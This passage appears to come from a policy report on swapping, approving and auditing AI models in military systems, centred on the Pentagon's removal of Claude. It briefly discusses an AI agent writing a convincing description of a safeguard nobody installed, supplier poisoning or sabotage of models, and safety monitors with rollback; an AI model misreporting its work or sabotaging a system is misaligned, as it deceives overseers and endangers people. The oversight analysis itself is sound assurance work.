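The owner also needs rules for retesting. Each new AI model should undergo the same deliberate attempts to break the limits as its predecessor, including the fastest commands it can send. Engineers should also recalculate the limits whenever the aircraft's weight, sensors or computers change. Brat and Pai recommend recording the monitor's data for later analysis, which would let the owner compare the number of interventions per flying hour before and after each change. A sudden increase could mean that the new model flies less safely,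 or that the limits no longer suit the aircraft. A fall to zero could mean that the model has improved or that the monitor has stopped working, so the owner should test the monitor regularly.

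## Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

Engineers had prepared the X-62A for changes of AI, so several AI agents could fly it within a few days of each other. The Pentagon was much less prepared to replace Claude, Anthropic's language model, when it ordered the model's removal from military systems in February 2026. Until then, Claude was the only language model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Removing it took about seven months. This was probably easier than replacing an AI component on most long-lived platforms will be, because the work involved command and intelligence software and did not have to wait for a ship to reach a dockyard.

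### Two limits on use

The Pentagon has used Claude mainly through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Mathews (2026). In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

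Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that both categories had large grey areas. The official said the military could not negotiate each use with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

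After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a warning that the company might cut off access, or that the model might refuse a request during the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael then alerted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the department's dependence on one supplier.

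Talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in military work. The government had previously reserved this designation for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon said on 5 March that it had formally notified the company, Fortune (2026) reports. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were still using Claude.

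Anthropic sued, and the courts have split over the two laws the Pentagon had relied on. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the military has wide latitude to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November, although 17 former officials had urged the court to reconsider it (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge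 D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

### What the military had built around Claude

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no direct connection to weapons. This should have made it fairly easy to remove, but staff and contractors had built a lot of other software around it.

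Much of that software was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (automated series of tasks). A person familiar with the matter told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven.

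Suppose a workflow prompts Claude to list the time, place and source of every missile launcher sighting in a day's intelligence reports, and a second program plots the sightings on a map. Given the same prompt, a new model might write the times in a different format, which would break the map program. It might also merge two similar reports, so that a second launcher never appeared on the map. Developers would notice the first fault at once, but they might find the second only by comparing both models' output on the same reports.

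Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Claude drew on several data sources, and staff had to disconnect each integration separately. Any replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified network.

Users had to change their habits too. Kahn worries that users who learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes will keep looking for those when the new model makes different ones. Sailors on USS John S. McCain who had trained on another ship's steering faced a similar problem. The most experienced users may be most at risk, because they built the most elaborate workflows and relied most on knowing Claude's weaknesses.

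The Pentagon also had to find out where Claude was in use, so it ordered contractors, including major defence firms, to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. Obsolescence managers keep parts lists for this purpose, and a similar list of AI components would have saved time.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Staff who preferred Claude stalled, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the two sides would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or keep the option of returning to Anthropic.

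Meanwhile, some staff returned to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. This served as a fallback, but it would not work for every task. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). With 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the software, so he may be overstating the savings. But even if the new method takes ten times as long as he says, a headquarters that has reassigned most of its planners cannot quickly go back to the old one.

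### From minutes to eighteen months

Predictions of how long replacing Claude would take varied widely. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) includes one from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

| Time | Task | Who gave the figure | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Swapping one model for another on a classified network | Scientific American; a source close to Palantir also called the swap "simple" | Palantir sells customers the ability to change models |
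| More than a month | Starting the move away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran | Stanley, in Bloomberg | He speaks for the department that had to carry out the order |
| Months | Recertifying systems that run on Anthropic's products | An unnamed contractor, in Air Force Times | Contractors might prefer to keep a product they already use |
| 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an existing one | Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security, in Air Force Times | His company is a government contractor, and he has helped the military adopt chatbots |

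The claim that replacement takes minutes is believable for the trained model alone, but not for the prompts, workflows and data connections around it in Maven. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would "probably be integrated with other large language models" (Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026)). This suggests much of the work was still to be done.

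The removal took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate, for several possible reasons. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, so the Pentagon did not have to look for a new supplier. Maven stayed in place, which left less to certify than an entirely new system would have. The order also came from the president, and one official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to lose a career over it. Officials may also have saved time by testing less, which the completion date alone cannot rule out.

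It is also hard to tell whether the replacements work as well. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Earlier in the year, a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since a fast model can be inconsistent and the suppliers released new versions in between. But users' preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. The Pentagon could do what the Navy did with its sonar recordings and test every model on the same set of old intelligence reports whose correct interpretation it now knows.

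### Conflicting accounts of Maven

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, about two weeks after the original deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

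A BBC report of 5 October, as relayed by Genbeta, gave a different account of Maven. It said Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. The BBC's sources were former defence officials and contractors who had worked with the Pentagon on AI, most of them anonymous. They said the military had used Claude until late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. In the same report, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced them, with no effect on operations.

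Accounts of the BBC report also differ on what caused the delay. Genbeta says nobody had explained it, while 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems.

Michael and the BBC's sources may have meant different things by the same words. Palantir could have made other models available in Maven months earlier and left Claude running for some users or tasks. Michael might have been describing the main version of Maven while the sources were using another. One side may also have been wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as quick and smooth, while some of the BBC's sources had left the department and may have had old information.

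The public evidence does not settle the matter, but good logs could. If Maven records which model and version answered each request, an auditor could find the last request that Claude answered. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need the same record to determine which model had processed the intelligence. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as removal, because code that Claude wrote could stay in use long after the model is gone.

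### Losing a model at short notice

The phase-out gave users six months' warning, which they may not get next time. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

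The US government ordered the withdrawal of Claude, so a friendly relationship with Anthropic would not have helped. This differs from the causes a buyer might expect, such as a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a change in the supplier's policy. Foreign buyers are especially exposed to such orders. NATO, for example, has bought the Maven Smart System, and many of the models that can run in it come from American companies.

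How much a military user loses depends partly on where the model runs. A ship that sends its requests to a supplier's servers would lose the model as soon as the supplier shut off access, while one with its own copy could keep running it without updates if the contract and the law allowed it. During the phase-out, the Pentagon ordered its staff to give up a model that still worked, so a stored copy would not have helped them.

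Nineteen days is also much less time than the Pentagon needed to replace Claude. A navy that has to rebuild its workflows before using another model would still be rebuilding them when the first model became available again. Only a standby model or a fallback mode prepared beforehand would help.

### Several models instead of one

Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading supplier can change from month to month. According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so a buyer can keep a copy and run the model without the developer's help. At the end of August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent,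 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Having several models protects a unit well against separate failures. If a model is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, a unit that depends on it loses it for about 175 hours a year. If the unit can use any of three such models, and they fail independently, all three are down together for only about four minutes a year. But a single government order withdrawing all three for 19 days would leave the unit with none for 456 hours. A long failure of the platform through which the unit reaches the models would also cut it off from all three.

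The extra models also have to be kept ready. Suppose a headquarters has 40 workflows and each supplier updates its model four times a year. Testing every workflow after each update would take 160 tests a year with one model and 480 with three. The headquarters could instead keep one standby and test it only on the ten most important workflows, for a total of 200 tests a year. If it had to switch to the standby in an emergency, it would lose the other 30 workflows for a while.

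Another way to keep a model replaceable is to build very little on it, but this makes it less useful. One official told Vincent that with Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the models to an inbox. The Pentagon could probably replace a model on that portal easily. As the Pentagon adds the features that users want, each model will become harder to remove, unless developers design the new workflows to run on more than one model.

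Users can also misuse a choice of models by asking one after another until they get the answer they want. Sankar says that users who build AI applications pick the models themselves. Suppose three models each wrongly accept a doubtful target identification 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A user who keeps asking until one of them agrees has a 14 per cent chance of getting a wrong "yes". Requiring all three to agree would cut that chance to about one in 8,000, but would also reject more correct identifications. Models that share training data will often make the same mistakes, so the real chance of a wrong "yes" under that rule would probably be higher. Either way, the log should include the answers that the user rejected.

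### Putting the controls in state hands

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a more thorough remedy. It defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six parts of any decision that AI supports. A supplier could still provide the best model available, but the state would own the software around it. That software would choose which model receives a task, check the output against the state's rules, send important decisions to a person and record what happened. The table applies the six controls to the Claude case.

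| Control | What the state decides | The Pentagon and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Anthropic excluded two uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task | Claude was at first the only approved model on classified networks |
| Version | When to change, keep or restore a model | Removal took about seven months |
| Constraint | What the system refuses and when it asks for review | Michael feared that Claude might refuse a request during an operation |
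| Audit | What the system records and who can examine it | Public accounts disagree about when Claude left Maven |
| Action | Who gives final approval | Claude had no direct connection to weapons |

Wei and Shu usefully suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They also want every model's output converted into a common format before other software uses it. In the missile-launcher example, this conversion would keep a change of time format from stopping the map program, but it would not restore a sighting that the new model had left out.

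Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design. They also promote their own framework, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose inner workings they keep secret. A government that bought control software on those terms could be unable to audit the part meant to give it control.

State-owned software around a model can block an answer, get a second opinion or send the task elsewhere, but it cannot make the model perform a task it refuses. To control refusals as fully as Wei and Shu propose, the state would need another model that will perform the task, or the right and ability to retrain the one it has. Open-weight models make retraining possible, but the buyer is then responsible for testing the result.

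The Pentagon's present arrangement differs from the proposal in that Palantir supplies the platform that connects the models. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Sankar says the ability to switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. The Pentagon has therefore become less dependent on any one model, but probably more dependent on Palantir. If it had to remove Maven, it would have to move the data, workflows and users of all those older systems at once. Owning the prompts, logs and interface descriptions, even while Palantir runs the platform, would make that move easier.

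### Replacing a model and losing its limits

Anthropic's two limits were a fragile form of constraint. A supplier can write a limit into its contract or train the model to refuse certain requests, but neither applies once the buyer has changed supplier and removed the model. A supplier may also struggle to tell whether a customer on a classified network is following the contract. After the Maduro raid, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude.

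The Pentagon argues that suppliers never had the right to set such limits, and that once the military buys a tool, its own standards and procedures determine how to use it (Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026)). Michael added that law and policy already barred both of the disputed uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The democratic case for this position is that voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's terms of service. A company can also drop its limits at any time, which makes them a poor basis for forty years of oversight. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, also supported the blacklisting, though his company competes to sell AI to the Pentagon.

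The case for supplier limits is that the law may be out of date. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that surveillance law does not account for AI. The Pentagon can already collect many kinds of personal information, from social media posts to gun permits, and AI could make it practical to combine them for millions of people. Permitting "all lawful purposes" would allow any such use that Congress had not yet forbidden. A supplier's refusal gives legislators time to consider such uses. It also provides a check from outside the armed forces, which would otherwise be judging their own conduct.

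Easy replacement weakens that check. If four suppliers can do the same job, a buyer can choose the one with the fewest limits, and the others may relax theirs to win the work back. But the Pentagon still faced some limits after changing supplier. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added protections against surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public, Scientific American reports. An OpenAI robotics engineer resigned over the agreement. Public pressure on several companies can therefore preserve a limit that one company could not defend alone, but only if the public finds out what the contracts allow.

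The blacklisting went further than replacement. Judge Lin accepted that the military could choose other companies but found that it had punished Anthropic unlawfully, whereas the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law. The threat of blacklisting matters for audits as well as usage limits, because a supplier has more reason to keep quiet about a dangerous fault or a risky use if speaking up could lose it business with every defence contractor rather than just one contract.

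The appeals court's concern about Anthropic's influence over its models is reasonable, because a supplier that can change a model remotely could also sabotage it. Michael had said that a rogue developer might "poison the model". But suppliers use the same kind of access to correct faults. Whether or not it trusts the supplier, a buyer can reduce the danger by keeping its own copy of each model and testing every update before installing it.

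Making a model easy to replace gives more power to whoever can order the replacement. An inspector who finds that a model mislabels ferries can have it removed, and a commander who dislikes a model's refusals may be able to do the same. If legislators want a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons to last as long as the platform, they need to put it in law, and the armed forces need to build it into software that stays when the model changes. Before each replacement, officials could list the limits in the outgoing supplier's contract and model, and record who decided to keep or drop each one. Otherwise, a ship that goes through forty models could gain and lose limits with every change of supplier, without anyone deciding that it should.

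## Approving changes to AI already in service

A ship's AI can also change while its supplier stays the same. The supplier may retrain the model on recent images, correct a fault or move the model to a new processor, and each time somebody has to decide whether the earlier approval still holds. In the United States, that decision falls under separate rules for autonomous weapons, software purchasing and computer security. All require some testing or monitoring, but they leave much of the decision to individual officials.

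### When an autonomous weapon changes

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected, although its software may find, identify and rank possible targets. A destroyer's weapons would be semi-autonomous if an officer used the recognition model's labels to choose each target, and autonomous if a label could start an attack by itself.

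After a weapon's first operational tests, any change must undergo appropriate testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests of each one. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

These triggers suit conventional software better than a trained model. Suppose a weapon moves from "tracking" to "ready to fire" when its model labels a vessel as an attack craft. A retrained model might give that label to many more fishing boats, even though the list of states and the permitted moves between them stayed the same. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the triggers would not prompt testers to repeat the larger operational test. A navy could close this gap by requiring a fixed minimum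 set of tests for every retrained model.

A weapon can become less safe even if it doesn't change, so the directive also requires the service that owns it to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. One such change would be an opponent repainting its hulls to fool the weapon's camera.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantial enough to put it outside the earlier approvals.

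"Substantially" has no numerical definition, so whether a replacement model needs a new review depends largely on how officials worded the first approval. Almost any replacement would fit an approval for "a model that identifies hostile vessels", but every replacement might need a new review if they approved a specific version with a specific error rate.

These officials would never review many shipboard weapons. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. A destroyer could therefore use forty successive missile-defence models without a senior review. The exemption makes sense for a weapon that has seconds to respond, but it means the ordinary testing of changes has to be good. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

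### Revisions in Washington and a broader British rule

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. This is probably the order that Weaver (2026) described on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, in which case the deadline passed in early September. There seems to be no public report of a new edition.

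A Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the senior review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. The operational test office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. That cut would make it difficult to retest every changed model.

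Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence and throughout its life. The American Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a model that predicts engine failures would fall under the British rule but not the American one. JSP 936 also makes senior officers in each major defence organisation responsible for overseeing the ethical risks of its AI. It deals mainly with responsibilities and process, and sets no general error rate at which a retrained model must go back for approval, so each team has to work out the rate for its own system.

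### Buying software and authorising it

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's preferred process for buying software. A programme first plans how it will buy, test, protect and support the product, then delivers a basic version and improves it through frequent releases. Its governing instruction, 5000.87, dates from October 2020. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later edition among changes up to April 2026, and a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September still cites the 2020 text.

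Software also needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network. An official grants it after judging the security risk acceptable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said approval can take as long as two years, which would make a model outdated before it reached users, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

The security rules have changed more than the purchasing rules. In April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer (CIO) announced a fast-track process that would use AI tools, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That July, the CIO's office published a guide that covers cybersecurity risks specific to AI systems and advises programmes to involve security specialists as early as possible.

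*Accelerated Mission Software*, a September 2026 instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), promotes continuous authorisation. Under this approach, developers produce security evidence automatically as they build and test software, instead of assembling a new file of documents for every release, and officials keep monitoring the software in use. For each AI capability, the armed forces must set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm satisfactory results before deployment, and monitor the benchmarks continuously in operation. Software must also have a way to recover from faults or return to an earlier version.

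This is an improvement for models that change often. But the instruction's section on AI does not specify what should happen when a model in service falls below its benchmark, so someone has to decide whether the navy should retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The instruction also requires a record of the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clearly covers an AI tool that wrote part of the combat system, but less clearly covers the images a supplier used to train the recognition model.

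### Following a targeting model through the rules

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway gives programme offices enough direction to buy AI. Because few outsiders can see inside real programmes, they used a hypothetical programme for a targeting AI. The AI combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, who makes the final decision. It runs on computers in the field with poor network connections, which makes it harder to update.

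They took this programme through the pathway's planning phase and compared what it would need with what 20 policy and guidance documents provided. For each of five concerns, they coded the guidance as explicit if it gave a direct instruction, partial if relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if it offered nothing useful. They did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program, to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the pathway.

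| Concern | Coverage | Main weakness for the targeting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording the data's origin, versions and label quality |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | Drift detection, retraining triggers and performance thresholds only partly specified |
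| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review points or criteria for decisions |

Drift is a change in a model's performance as conditions change. Lugo and Davis found that the guidance supports monitoring and updates after purchase, but lacks clear triggers for action. A programme office could watch its model get worse for a year without being required to retrain it or seek a new authorisation.

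The weakness in traceability makes this worse. If the office cannot link a release to the exact data, weights and settings that produced it, the office may be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from poisoned training data, a hacked program or a compromised model, or to return with confidence to a version that worked. The flight-planning program needed much less traceability because its data came from established sources and ordinary version control could track its releases.

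One person, who has worked in defence acquisition, did all the coding for the study, so another expert might have drawn the line between "partial" and "explicit" elsewhere. The study also covers only the planning phase of an invented programme, and a capable office could fill many of the gaps itself. The documents date from November 2025 or earlier. The September 2026 instruction has since strengthened the duty to monitor, but it did not add the missing triggers.

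The trigger for a review can be simple. Suppose the recognition model had an error rate of 2 per cent in testing, and the crew later establishes the true identity of 500 vessels that it labelled at sea. About 10 errors would be normal. If the navy reviews the model whenever it finds 16 or more, and the error rate is still 2 per cent, it will hold a needless review about 5 per cent of the time. If the error rate has doubled to 4 per cent, the navy will detect the change about 85 per cent of the time. A threshold of 20 would almost eliminate needless reviews but would miss a doubled error rate nearly half the time. Identifying the 500 vessels is harder than setting the threshold, especially for vessels that never came close.

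### How far approval falls behind

A slow approval process leaves crews with old models even if the supplier updates them frequently. Suppose approval takes *C* months, a new version appears every *U* months, and officials can work on several versions at once. When a version enters service, the supplier will have released about *C*/*U* newer ones. One contractor's estimate for certifying a replacement for Claude has an upper end of 18 months. If approval takes that long and a new version appears every six months, the crew's model is three releases behind. It would be eight behind with Stanley's two years and the thirteen-week builds that the US Navy has asked about for submarines.

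Officials in the first example would have three approvals under way at any time. If they could handle only one at a time, they would have to skip versions. A model would be three releases behind when it entered service and six behind when it was replaced, because officials would need 18 months to examine its successor.

The table compares three ways to reduce the delay. It assumes that approvals can overlap.

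| Approach | Approval time | Time between versions | Releases behind on entering service | Model's age on entering service | Age when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 months | 6 months | 3 | 18 months | 24 months |
| Faster approval | 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fewer releases | 18 months | 18 months | 1 | 18 months | 36 months |
| Range approved in advance | 1 month | 6 months | Less than 1 | 1 month | 7 months |

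Releasing fewer versions greatly reduces the number of releases the crew's model is behind, but the model is just as old when it arrives and a year older when it is replaced. Fewer releases save testing and retraining, so this approach may suit a model whose task hardly changes, such as one that reads engine gauges, but it would be a poor choice for one that has to keep up with an enemy's new decoys.

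AI agents can speed up approval most when the delay comes from paperwork. The Pentagon is testing them on compliance tasks that now require people to type long documents. If documents and queues take up 12 of the 18 months, an agent could save most of a year, but it could not shorten a six-month sea trial. An agent might also write a convincing description of a safeguard that nobody has installed, so officials would need to check a sample of its statements against the actual system.

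Approving a range of changes in advance saves the most time, because officials make the difficult judgements once. For the recognition model, they might allow the supplier to retrain on new images as long as the model keeps the same labels, sensors and processor, operates in the same waters, and passes a hidden test. Each new version would then need only a check that it stays within those limits. A new type of target, another sensor or permission to start an attack would fall outside them and need full approval. Directive 3000.09 is compatible with this approach, since a modified weapon needs another senior review only if it falls outside the earlier approval.

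The limits have to refer to a fixed standard. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten acceptable updates could raise the error rate from 2 to 7 per cent. An overall average can also hide a serious change, because a model might improve on warships, which are easy to photograph, while getting worse on ferries. Officials should set a maximum error rate for each important type of vessel and keep it the same for every version. They should also give the approval an end date, since what made sense in 2027 may not fit the waters or the enemies of 2040.

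### A controlled upgrade

Even an approved version can fail when it meets the rest of the ship. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose treating each new version as a candidate that has to earn its place, and they check four kinds of compatibility. On a destroyer, these would be:

- **Interface:** the combat system can still call the model and read its labels.
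- **Policy:** the existing restrictions still cover everything the new version can do, including any extra data or permissions it requests.
- **Behaviour:** the new version does not act in unwanted ways that the old one avoided.
- **Recovery:** the crew and the safety monitor can still stop it, and the old version can still take over.

The checks fit into a sequence of steps:

1. Engineers confirm that the candidate is the version the supplier tested, and check its interface and permissions.
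2. They run it in isolation on recorded and simulated data.
3. They run it beside the old version on live data, without connecting it to anything that acts on its output. This is a "shadow" trial.
4. Someone with authority decides whether to admit it, and records the reasons.
5. The crew uses it under close monitoring, with the old version ready.
6. If it crosses a set limit, the crew returns to the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

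A shadow trial uses reviewers' time efficiently. If a ship meets 50 vessels a day, a 60-day trial covers 3,000. If the two models disagree about one vessel in 200, reviewers have only 15 cases to examine closely. They should also check a random sample of the others, because both models may have made the same mistake. Nobody acts on the new labels during the trial, so the navy still needs an exercise with sailors to see how the crew would respond to them.

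Qin and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that handle objects. They put the system through six rounds of upgrades and repeated the experiment with 15 random starting points. Some upgrades were harmless, while others changed an interface, requested excessive permissions, behaved unsafely or interfered with recovery.

| Result | Immediate upgrade | Controlled upgrade |
|---|---|---|
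| Tasks completed successfully | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 60% by the last round | None in any round |

The controlled method had a task success rate 5.5 percentage points lower, but it activated no unsafe version. Shadow trials found 40 per cent of the faults that upgrades introduced, all of which isolated testing had missed. This is the most useful result for a navy, because shadow trials are the step that a hurried programme is most likely to skip.

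There were no unsafe activations in the 90 cases (six rounds with 15 starting points), but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, even if all the cases were independent. Rollback worked in only 79.8 per cent of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. A ship therefore still needs a fallback mode.

The experiments also differ greatly from the use of weapons. A robot arm that drops a block can try again, and nobody was trying to deceive the simulated robots. The experiments do not show how a tired crew would handle a rollback during an attack, or whether officials under pressure would reject a faster model that had failed one check. They are better evidence for the order of the steps than for any particular success rate.

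Someone other than the supplier should make the decision in step 4, because the supplier benefits from a quick release. A commander could refuse an approved version during an operation but should not be able to authorize an unapproved one alone. A qualified officer might need only an hour to review the results for a version within a range approved in advance. A larger change should go back to the officials who granted the original approval.

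Rollback needs preparation too. The old model must still be aboard and have valid security approval, with software that can read the current data, and the crew must remember how it behaves. If the navy installed the new version to close a security flaw, rolling back would reopen it, so the crew might have to disconnect the old model from the network before using it. Rollback also cannot undo an attack that has already happened, so run-time assurance or human approval must still limit what a newly admitted model can do.

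### What the Army could not see

Monitoring, rollback and investigation depend on records, and a prototype of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system lacked some basic ones. The system shares data between units and helps commanders make decisions, partly with AI. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build the prototype for one division, with Palantir and Microsoft among Anduril's partners.

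On 5 September, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in a memo that the prototype was a "very high risk". According to accounts of the memo published by Breaking Defense and Reuters in October, any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The Army could not see what users were doing, because the system did not log their actions. It also could not confirm that the software was secure. Some third-party applications had not gone through the Army's security assessment, and one of them contained 25 serious code vulnerabilities.

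The Army and the contractors responded that the memo was out of date. The Army's chief information officer described it as part of the normal process of finding and reducing security risks, and officials said they had dealt with the problems. Anduril called the memo an old snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the memo, because the specific flaws were in other companies' applications.

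Early prototypes often have security gaps, and the Army deserves credit because one of its own officials found these within about two months of the contract. The Army and the contractors say they fixed the gaps, but the public has no independent confirmation. New logging also cannot recover actions that the system failed to record earlier, so a logger installed in October would not show whether someone had copied a classified file in August.

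The memo was about security, but the same gap would have hampered an investigation of the AI. If the system had recommended an attack on the wrong building, investigators could not have established who had seen the recommendation, whether someone had altered the data behind it, or which other application had supplied that data.

### What a log has to hold

For a changing AI component, a useful log has to cover the model, the people who use it and the changes to both.

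| Question after an incident | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which model was running? | A unique fingerprint of the model file, plus its settings and supporting software |
| What did it receive? | The sensor data, or a sample of it, with the time and the condition of each sensor |
| What did it produce? | The label, its confidence and any warnings |
| What did people do? | Who saw the output, and whether they accepted, changed or ignored it |
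| Did a safeguard act? | Each time a monitor intervened or a person switched the model off |
| Who changed the system? | Who installed, approved or rolled back each version, and why |
| Who looked at the data? | Every user's access, including access by the supplier's staff |

The Department of Defense requires weapons to use technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but Directive 3000.09 does not list records like these. The Senate committee's draft is more specific and asks for the "logic" behind target selection. A trained model has no readable rules to save, so the closest equivalent is to keep the exact model and its inputs. Investigators can then run it again and test which details in the image change its output.

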